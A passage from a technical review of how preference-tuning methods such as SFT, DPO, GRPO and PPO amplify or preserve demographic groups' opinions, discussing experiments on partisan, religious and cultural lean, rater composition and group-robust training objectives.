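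On covered questions, all five paths amplified the imbalance on average, and the two that ended in GRPO amplified it least. The only negative result among the 45 combinations came from Qwen on education, after GRPO and then DPO. Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues added five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT data, updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, or started from instruction-tuned models.

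One stage of DPO after SFT amplified more than one stage of GRPO in all nine combinations of model and group pair. The average difference was about 13 points for Qwen, 6 for Llama and 4 for OLMo. The OLMo difference could be due to chance, at least for party. There the difference was 3 points, and GRPO's amplification at a given mixture had a standard deviation of about 7 points across random seeds.

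DPO and GRPO both moved the models towards whichever group supplied more of the data, and neither consistently favoured one party. After training on a balanced mixture, the models sided with Democrats on 49 to 54% of covered questions under DPO and 42 to 54% under GRPO.

The results for religion hint at a difference in direction between DPO and GRPO. After balanced training, the models sided with evangelicals on uncovered questions 29 to 52% of the time under DPO and 48 to 67% under GRPO, and all three models did so more often under GRPO. But there were only 52 such questions, and Liu and colleagues repeated runs with other seeds only for party.

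### Why a proportional model would also score as amplifying

Amplification is hard to avoid because the agreement score counts only the most probable answer. Suppose a model learns a 60–40 mixture perfectly and gives the Democratic answer 60% probability on every question. Its most probable answer is then always the Democratic one, so its agreement score is 1.0 and its amplification score is 0.4.

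The real data were less uniform, because each question had 25 differently worded copies. If the labels were spread over the copies at random, about 15% of questions in a 60–40 mixture would have more Republican labels than Democratic ones. A model that matched each question's label shares exactly would have an average amplification of about 21 points, more than any of the five paths produced.

A positive score therefore describes what people would see from a model that always gives its most probable answer, but it doesn't show that training exaggerated the groups' shares in the model's probabilities. After DPO, such a model would side less than a tenth of the time with a group that supplied a quarter of the data.

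Liu and colleagues also calculated agreement from full answer distributions. Amplification on covered questions was then lower for all five paths, most of all for SFT, but stayed positive. This version compares the model's distance from each group with the distance between the groups, which creates a different problem when the groups nearly agree. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes 60% of the time gets the maximum Democratic score. The training data contained only majority answers, so even a model that copied the data would answer such questions more one-sidedly than the real groups.

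SFT's score fell most because SFT left the models least certain. Liu and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0 (equal probability on every option) to 1 (all the probability on one option). After balanced training, certainty was below 0.25 with SFT, about 0.5 with GRPO, about 0.7 with DPO and over 0.9 with DPO followed by GRPO.

Uneven splits on individual questions could explain why DPO made the models so certain when the data favoured neither group overall. The 25 copies of a question can't split evenly, and a split of 15 to 10 would be common. At the optimum, DPO turns that 60–40 split into 98–2 when $\beta = 0.1$ and the model starts evenly. The models could therefore have become confident in favour of one group on some questions and the other group on the rest.

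### Why GRPO amplified less

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how varied a model's answers are. If all eight answers to a prompt choose the same option, they earn nearly the same reward and GRPO has little to learn from. When a model chooses one option 95% of the time, all eight answers will match on about 66% of prompts, and when it chooses that option 99% of the time, they will match on about 92%. DPO always has two different answers to compare because they come from the dataset.

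This would also explain why the order of the stages mattered. DPO makes the model confident, so a GRPO stage that follows it gets little signal and amplifies least. DPO doesn't need varied samples, so amplification stays strong when DPO comes last.

The account is plausible, but Liu and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and the differences between models don't obviously fit it. OLMo was almost completely certain after GRPO and amplified strongly, while Qwen was the least certain and hardly amplified.

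If the account is right, GRPO amplifies less because it learns less of the data, not because it represents the data more fairly. In a 60–40 mixture, the larger group's answer earns a reward 60% of the time and the smaller group's 40%, so always giving the larger group's answer maximizes the average reward. Liu and colleagues also set the penalty for leaving the reference model to zero, so nothing in the objective offset this incentive. With enough training, GRPO might amplify as much as DPO or more.

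A different reward can make GRPO match a distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training models so that the answers they sample match the percentages they state. Giving every answer in a set the same score had no effect, because GRPO subtracts the set's average reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero. The method worked when it scored each answer separately, rewarding outcomes the model produced too rarely and penalising those it produced too often.

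Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that ordinary GRPO favours common preferences. Their version compares each answer's reward with the past average for users of the same type, instead of with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. In a test of movie recommendations, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best- and worst-served types of user fell only from 12.5 to 11.3 points, so this is weak evidence that ordinary GRPO suppresses minorities. The result also doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who compared GRPO with DPO rather than with a modified GRPO.

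### Uncovered questions and reasoning

On questions outside the training data, the models still leaned towards the group with more data, but by less than its share of that data. Agreement with a group rose as its share increased from about 30% to 70% and then levelled off, which is why the average amplification scores are negative. The effect was weakest for education.

The difference between DPO and GRPO was also much smaller on uncovered questions (1.1 points) than on covered ones (7.7 points). This matters for ordinary preference tuning, where few prompts resemble survey questions.

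Part of the remaining lean may reflect a preference for certain option numbers rather than opinions. The test with reversed options suggested that the models had partly learned such a preference. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' majority answer had a higher number than the other group's. A model could learn from this to choose higher numbers, and would then seem to side with evangelicals on new questions whose options followed the same pattern.

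Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models that reason before answering. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning in support of each group's answer, while under GRPO the model wrote its own. With reasoning, agreement with a group rose roughly in proportion to its share of the training data. Amplification turned negative for the two paths ending in DPO, perhaps because the models were already almost certain of their answers and DPO could not concentrate them much further. That would not explain why reasoning also reduced amplification on other paths.

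### Removing an existing lean

Developers often start from a model that already has opinions, so in a second experiment Llama was given a partisan lean and then trained to remove it. The next table shows how much data from the other party was needed to return the most partisan models to neutral, defined as an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Second stage | Democratic share needed after SFT on Republican answers only | Republican share needed after SFT on Democratic answers only |
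|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | between 60 and 70% |
| GRPO | still Republican at 100% | 80% |

SFT imitates its training data, so a balanced mixture produced a balanced model whatever the starting point. DPO models trained on balanced data stayed close to their original lean. This is expected, because with equal numbers of labels in each direction, DPO's loss is lowest when both answers have the same implicit reward, which leaves the odds between them the same as in the reference model. A 70–30 split, by contrast, multiplies those odds by about 4,800 at the optimum when $\beta = 0.1$, enough to overturn a strong lean.

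GRPO could not move the most Republican model to neutral even when every reward went to Democratic answers, probably because the model almost never wrote a Democratic answer that could be rewarded. GRPO and DPO were about equally effective on models that started out less extreme.

Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were worse at removing a lean. With DPO and then GRPO, 4 of 11 starting points for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo did not reach equal agreement with the two parties under any mixture. The comparison is a little unfair because every stage before the last used the original partisan mixture, so the longer paths had two stages of training in the old direction before the final stage, which was meant to reverse it.

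The path that ends with DPO and then GRPO had low amplification, but it also kept the most of the starting model's lean. After balanced SFT and DPO stages, one Llama model still sided with evangelicals on 15% of covered questions, although its GRPO stage had rewarded only the other group's answers. A model that shifts only partly in its final stage of training will look proportional if the earlier stages happened to be balanced, so the path's low amplification may partly reflect this incomplete shift.

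A model's political lean was also less stable if a later training stage had reversed it. Halving the last stage's changes to a Llama model flipped an average of 59% of its answers if two-stage training had turned it from Republican to Democratic, but only 1% if it had been Democratic throughout. A lean can also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the partisan models' answers to tasks such as arithmetic problems, and the smaller models picked up a little of the lean. The average gaps between them on covered questions were 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with 62.8 between the partisan models themselves.

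### From a fixed rule to PPO's reward model

GRPO used no reward model in these experiments. An answer received no reward if it chose the wrong option, and between 0.7 and 1 if it chose the target, depending on how closely the wording matched. The program drew a new target each time a prompt came up.

PPO should have the same difficulty with rare answers, because it also learns only from sampled answers. This fits the results of Bhatia and colleagues, whose PPO runs barely changed models that had learned to give neutral answers.

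GRPO's low amplification may not carry over to PPO. In a 60–40 mixture, the fixed rule rewards the larger group's answer about six of every ten times a question comes up and the smaller group's answer the other four, so much of the training cancels out. A reward model that had learned the same 60–40 split would score the larger group's answer higher every time, so every update would favor that answer. PPO could therefore amplify the larger group's opinions faster than GRPO did here, though its penalty for moving away from the reference model would counteract this.

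Unlike the fixed rule, a reward model can also score answers to questions for which nobody has compared answers, so PPO might apply a group's opinions to new questions more than GRPO did, or apply them incorrectly.

The experiments therefore support the prediction that training on a model's own samples preserves more of its starting opinions, at least when the starting lean is extreme. They don't show that PPO amplifies a majority less than DPO does. Liu and colleagues' data and code are public, so someone could test this by training a reward model on their DPO pairs and running PPO against it.

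### DPO when beliefs conflict

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO does when people within one country disagree. They used GlobalOpinionQA questions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and had GPT-3.5 write conversational answers expressing each survey option. In the preference pairs, the share of preferred answers expressing each opinion matched the share of people in the country who held it, and each rejected answer expressed a different opinion picked at random.

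The experiments used two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, and tracked the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. DPO's loss falls as this margin grows, so the margin should rise during training. It did when the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion. When the chosen answer expressed the least common one, the margin was negative and kept falling, so DPO was training the model to reject minority answers even though the labels for those pairs favoured them.

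Some of this is unavoidable, because if one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the two margins are equal in size but opposite in sign, so they can't both be positive. An explicit reward model trained on the same votes has the same problem, since it also gives each answer a single score. The result therefore shows a weakness of training on pooled preferences. Yao and colleagues did not test whether PPO would do better.

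They also measured how far each model's distribution of opinions was from the country's, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match. These are the figures for Pythia, including those for their own method, GDPO:

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

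DPO started from an SFT model and moved it further from public opinion in all three countries. Liu and colleagues later found a smaller difference between SFT and DPO, which amplified about equally on their main measure. But that measure ignores how probability is spread over the options, where SFT and DPO differed most.

### A remedy that models the disagreement

Group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) separates the choice of an opinion from the writing of an answer. The model first produces a marker for a belief $b$, such as strong agreement, and then an answer that expresses it. The probability of an answer becomes

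$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid b, x)$$

The loss has two parts, one for each step. The first penalises the divergence between the model's distribution of beliefs and the survey's, and also trains the model to write out the belief. The second is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. If the public splits 60% to 40% in support on the immigration question, the first part would train the model to begin with "support" 60% of the time and "oppose" 40% of the time. The second would train it to prefer the supportive answer after "support" and the opposing answer after "oppose". The two preferences no longer conflict, because they apply in different contexts.

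Reward margins then rose for both majority and minority opinions, and GDPO matched opinions in all three countries better than SFT or DPO did. It also did best on a set of Amazon movie reviews, where the belief was a star rating. Training GPT-2 Large with GDPO took 16% longer than with DPO.

The comparison favours GDPO because its loss includes the target distribution, while DPO trains only on preference pairs. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of GDPO's loss separately, the belief part closed most of the gap and the DPO part did little to close it. So the improvement seems to come mainly from training the model on the share of people who hold each opinion. A similar step could probably be added to PPO.

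Later tests of GDPO have been less favourable. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested it on an extended version of GlobalOpinionQA, with the same two small models. Its win rate was 49.3% compared with DPO's 48.8% for GPT-2 Large, and 45.3% compared with 44.2% for Pythia. In the study by Wang, Peters and colleagues, GDPO's reviews and music descriptions mostly overlapped less with the reference texts than GRPO's did. However, neither test measured how closely the models' opinions matched a population's, which is what GDPO was designed to improve.

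GDPO also needs information that developers often lack. Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each country, and they acknowledge that many preference datasets don't state the beliefs behind people's choices. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) repeats this limitation. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring the beliefs with a language model, and showed how this might work on 300 examples from HH-RLHF. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes estimating the population's mix of preferences directly from the pairwise comparisons, without group labels.

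## Training on feedback from different demographic groups

Survey answers are convenient for experiments because researchers know which group gave each one. In practice, developers train on judgements of a model's answers, and few public datasets record who the human judges are. *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of biases that annotators share, reports that no known public dataset both identifies annotators and contains answers with a gender or racial marker, so one of its two tests uses biases that the researchers planted. Still, a few experiments have varied who gives real feedback, and two have also varied the training method.

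### One group's ratings at a time

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored chat model wrote the answers, and was sometimes instructed to respond as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

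Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The paper describes these differences in odds as differences in ratings, which makes them sound larger than they are. If half the women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of the men did.

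The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal amounts of data from the two groups in each comparison. They did this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus Conservative | emotional awareness | +0.049 |
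| White minus Black | emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus Male | toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in 100 counted as emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant, but feedback on one quality produced no significant difference in the other. For example, models trained on liberal and conservative feedback about emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity.

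These results show that the choice of raters can change a model, but not that each model came to reflect the group whose feedback it was trained on. GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by the same standard. The models trained on conservative feedback scored lower, but conservatives might have preferred their answers. Testing this would require people from each group to judge both sets of models.

It is also unclear what the models learned from the difference between groups. A DPO pair records only which answer got the higher rating, so if conservatives had simply scored every answer more generously, their pairs would have been the same as the liberals'. Either the groups ranked the answers differently, or the difference in generosity affected how the researchers turned ratings into pairs.

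### Keeping or removing disagreement

Before training with any algorithm, a developer has to decide what to do when raters disagree, as they did on about 85% of the answers here. Ali and colleagues compared five rules for handling disagreement by measuring how much DPO changed the models' toxicity under each rule.

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
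| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The results in the table have simpler explanations. Each answer had only about three raters, who used a five-point scale, so there was often no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. When two raters disagree, majority voting is therefore the same as picking one of them at random, which would explain why those two rules did about equally well. Averaging also leaves a single label per answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Only about 260 of the 1,761 answers had unanimous ratings, probably too few to teach the models much.

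The choice of rule clearly matters, but this may be because some rules produce noisier labels or less data. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the model still reflects a minority's views.

### DPO and GRPO on the same ratings

In their last experiment, the researchers pooled everyone's ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness and trained models on them with either DPO or GRPO. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for separate groups, so it shows how much the feedback changed the models under each method, but not whose views each method favoured.

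The two methods also received the feedback in different forms. DPO learned from pairs of higher- and lower-rated answers. GRPO's reward was based on a single rating, such as 1 if a rater strongly disagreed that the answer was toxic and 0.8 if the rater disagreed. But GRPO trains on new answers that no participant could have rated, and the paper doesn't explain how those answers got their rewards. If the program reused the rating of an existing answer to the same prompt, all the new answers to that prompt would have earned the same reward and GRPO would have learned nothing from them. That could explain why GRPO had so little effect. Ali and colleagues left PPO for future work.

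Since all these experiments used the same seven models and the same judge, their effects can be compared roughly:

| Choice | Options compared | Gap in toxicity | Gap in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | female or male | 0.035 | not significant |
| Raters | liberal or conservative | not significant | 0.049 |
| Raters | White or Black | not significant | 0.046 |
| Rating scale | five-point or binary | 0.044 | not tested |
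| Disagreement | every rating or most common | 0.084 | not tested |
| Algorithm | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

The paper's claim that technical choices have stronger effects than demographics holds mainly for toxicity, where the choice of algorithm made about four times as much difference as the raters' gender. For emotional awareness, the algorithm made about as much difference as the raters' politics.

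The models also seem to have learned a good deal that had little to do with any group. DPO on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from DPO on emotional awareness ratings. Raters from every group probably preferred polite answers to abusive ones. The choice of raters could matter far more on subjects like immigration, where groups want opposite answers, than it did here.

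### A more representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the rater demographics recorded in PRISM to make the dataset's feedback more representative of US adults. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on different selections of the data. One version used all 1,394 raters, and another used a panel of 145, drawn by lottery to match the US population on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. A third kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being on such a panel.

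In a test, GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. The panel model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, while the weighted version did so only 52.0% of the time.

The difference between those two figures suggests that better representation explains little of the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as an average over all the panels the lottery could draw. So if representation were the main cause, weighting should have worked about as well as the panel.

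A more likely explanation is repetition. The panel supplied 5,737 pairs, compared with 57,750 from all raters, but both runs had the same number of updates, so the panel model saw each pair about 20 times instead of twice. The researchers also tried a shorter run, in which the panel model's parameters changed about as much as those of the model trained on all raters. The panel model still ranked first, but even then it had seen each pair about 12 times. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers drew only one panel for training. And although the panel matched US demographics, only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States.

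### Answers that raters never see

Choosing raters more carefully can't help if the answers they compare all express similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. They made the comparison on two dimensions along which people's values vary worldwide: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

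People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values, but the models' English answers nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Raters usually compare at most four answers to a prompt. When a model wrote four answers, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one. A rater with traditional values would often have had no suitable answer to choose.

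The researchers then tried to teach models each of the four values by prompting, SFT, DPO and GRPO. All four methods struggled when the training answers came from PRISM, even though 21 models had written those answers. Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write sets of four answers at once that represented diverse values. Traditional answers now appeared in 60% of the sets and survival answers in 53%, and all four methods improved substantially.

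Sampling fresh answers during training, as GRPO does, therefore did not make up for the missing values. PPO would probably have the same problem. The researchers built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries, using the new way of generating answers.

### Who gains from the training

Training may benefit some groups more than others, even with suitable answers and equal amounts of data. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for 13 US groups, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. They rewrote OpinionQA questions as conversational prompts and the answer options as replies. In each preference pair, the chosen reply expressed the group's most common survey answer and the rejected reply expressed a different one. SFT used only the chosen replies.

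They tested the models on new questions for which the groups' most common answers differed:

| Training | Matches its own group | Matches another group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO separated the groups more than SFT did and, unlike SFT, made models less likely to give another group's answer. This is probably because the rejected replies often expressed other groups' opinions.

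After DPO, every group's model matched its group better than before, but the gaps between groups widened. The starting models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and the Democratic models gained more, so the gap roughly doubled. The starting models matched men better than women, but the women's models gained about three times as much as the men's and ended up the closer match. Both patterns held in all four starting models. Zhao and colleagues gave the groups in each comparison the same questions and the same number of pairs, so the unequal gains didn't come from one group having more data.

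When several groups share one model, how much of the data comes from each group also matters. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment. They measured the preference margin, which is how much more log-probability the model gives to the answer a person preferred than to the one they rejected. Education groups with fewer comparisons in the data tended to have smaller margins, a difference that an average over all comparisons would hide.

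Their alternative replaces DPO's fixed $\beta$ with a range of values, whose distribution the model learns during training. This accounts for the fact that some people hold their preferences more strongly than others. It increased average margins on PRISM without using group labels. However, a larger margin may only mean that training moved the model further. The method also models differences in how strongly people prefer an answer but not in which answer they prefer, so two groups with opposite views still have to share one score.

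*Who Benefits from Alignment?*, a study with simulated people by Berber and Oğuztüzün, found only a tiny demographic effect. They created 5,000 artificial "villagers" with ages, incomes and other attributes based on US census data, and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the villagers' pooled preferences about answers to everyday problems. A judge model scored how well the answers suited each villager, from 0 to 1, before and after training.

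Villagers with more education gained more, but only by 0.0008 per unit on the study's education scale. The effect was statistically significant, but even very small effects can easily reach significance with tens of thousands of scores. The type of problem mattered far more, as villagers gained 0.075 less on social problems than on financial ones. Age and income had no significant effect. Llama 3 also generated the data and judged the results, so the study may mostly reflect how that model portrays people with different levels of education.

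### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers who know which group each comparison came from can train for the group the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, proposed a version of DPO that does this. (The method's initials are also GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) If $D_g$ is the data from group $g$, the goal is

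$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

The algorithm keeps increasing the weight of groups with high losses. The researchers tested it with Gemma 2B on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a method related to DPO that has a squared loss. The algorithm improved results for the country with the worst results and narrowed the gaps between countries. But the prompts named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each.

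A model that isn't told which group is asking can't give each group its preferred answer. Suppose one group always prefers the pro-immigration answer and another always prefers the opposing one. If $m$ is the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's, the groups' losses are $-\log\sigma(m)$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The larger of these is smallest when $m = 0$, so the robust version keeps the starting model's lean, just as ordinary DPO does on balanced data. If the two answers start out equally likely, the robust version would leave the majority's answer at 50%, while ordinary DPO with a 60% majority and $\beta = 0.1$ would raise it to 98%.

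PPO can also account for different groups by combining a separate reward for each. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a small model for each group scores the answers PPO samples by predicting that group's preferences. A rule then combines these scores into one reward. *APPA* (2026) uses a similar design and adjusts the groups' weights during training to balance average and worst-group performance.

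The choice of rule can greatly change which answer the model favors. Suppose the larger group, with 60% of the population, scores the pro-immigration answer 1, the opposing answer 0 and a balanced answer 0.5, while the smaller group reverses the first two scores. If the model starts with equal probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, rewarding the population's average score gives the pro-immigration answer a probability of 67% at PPO's optimum and the balanced answer 24%. Rewarding each answer by its lowest group score gives the balanced answer 99%. If the training pairs contained only the two partisan answers, robust DPO could not learn to favor the balanced one, but PPO could if each group's reward model scored balanced answers correctly without having seen comparisons that included them.
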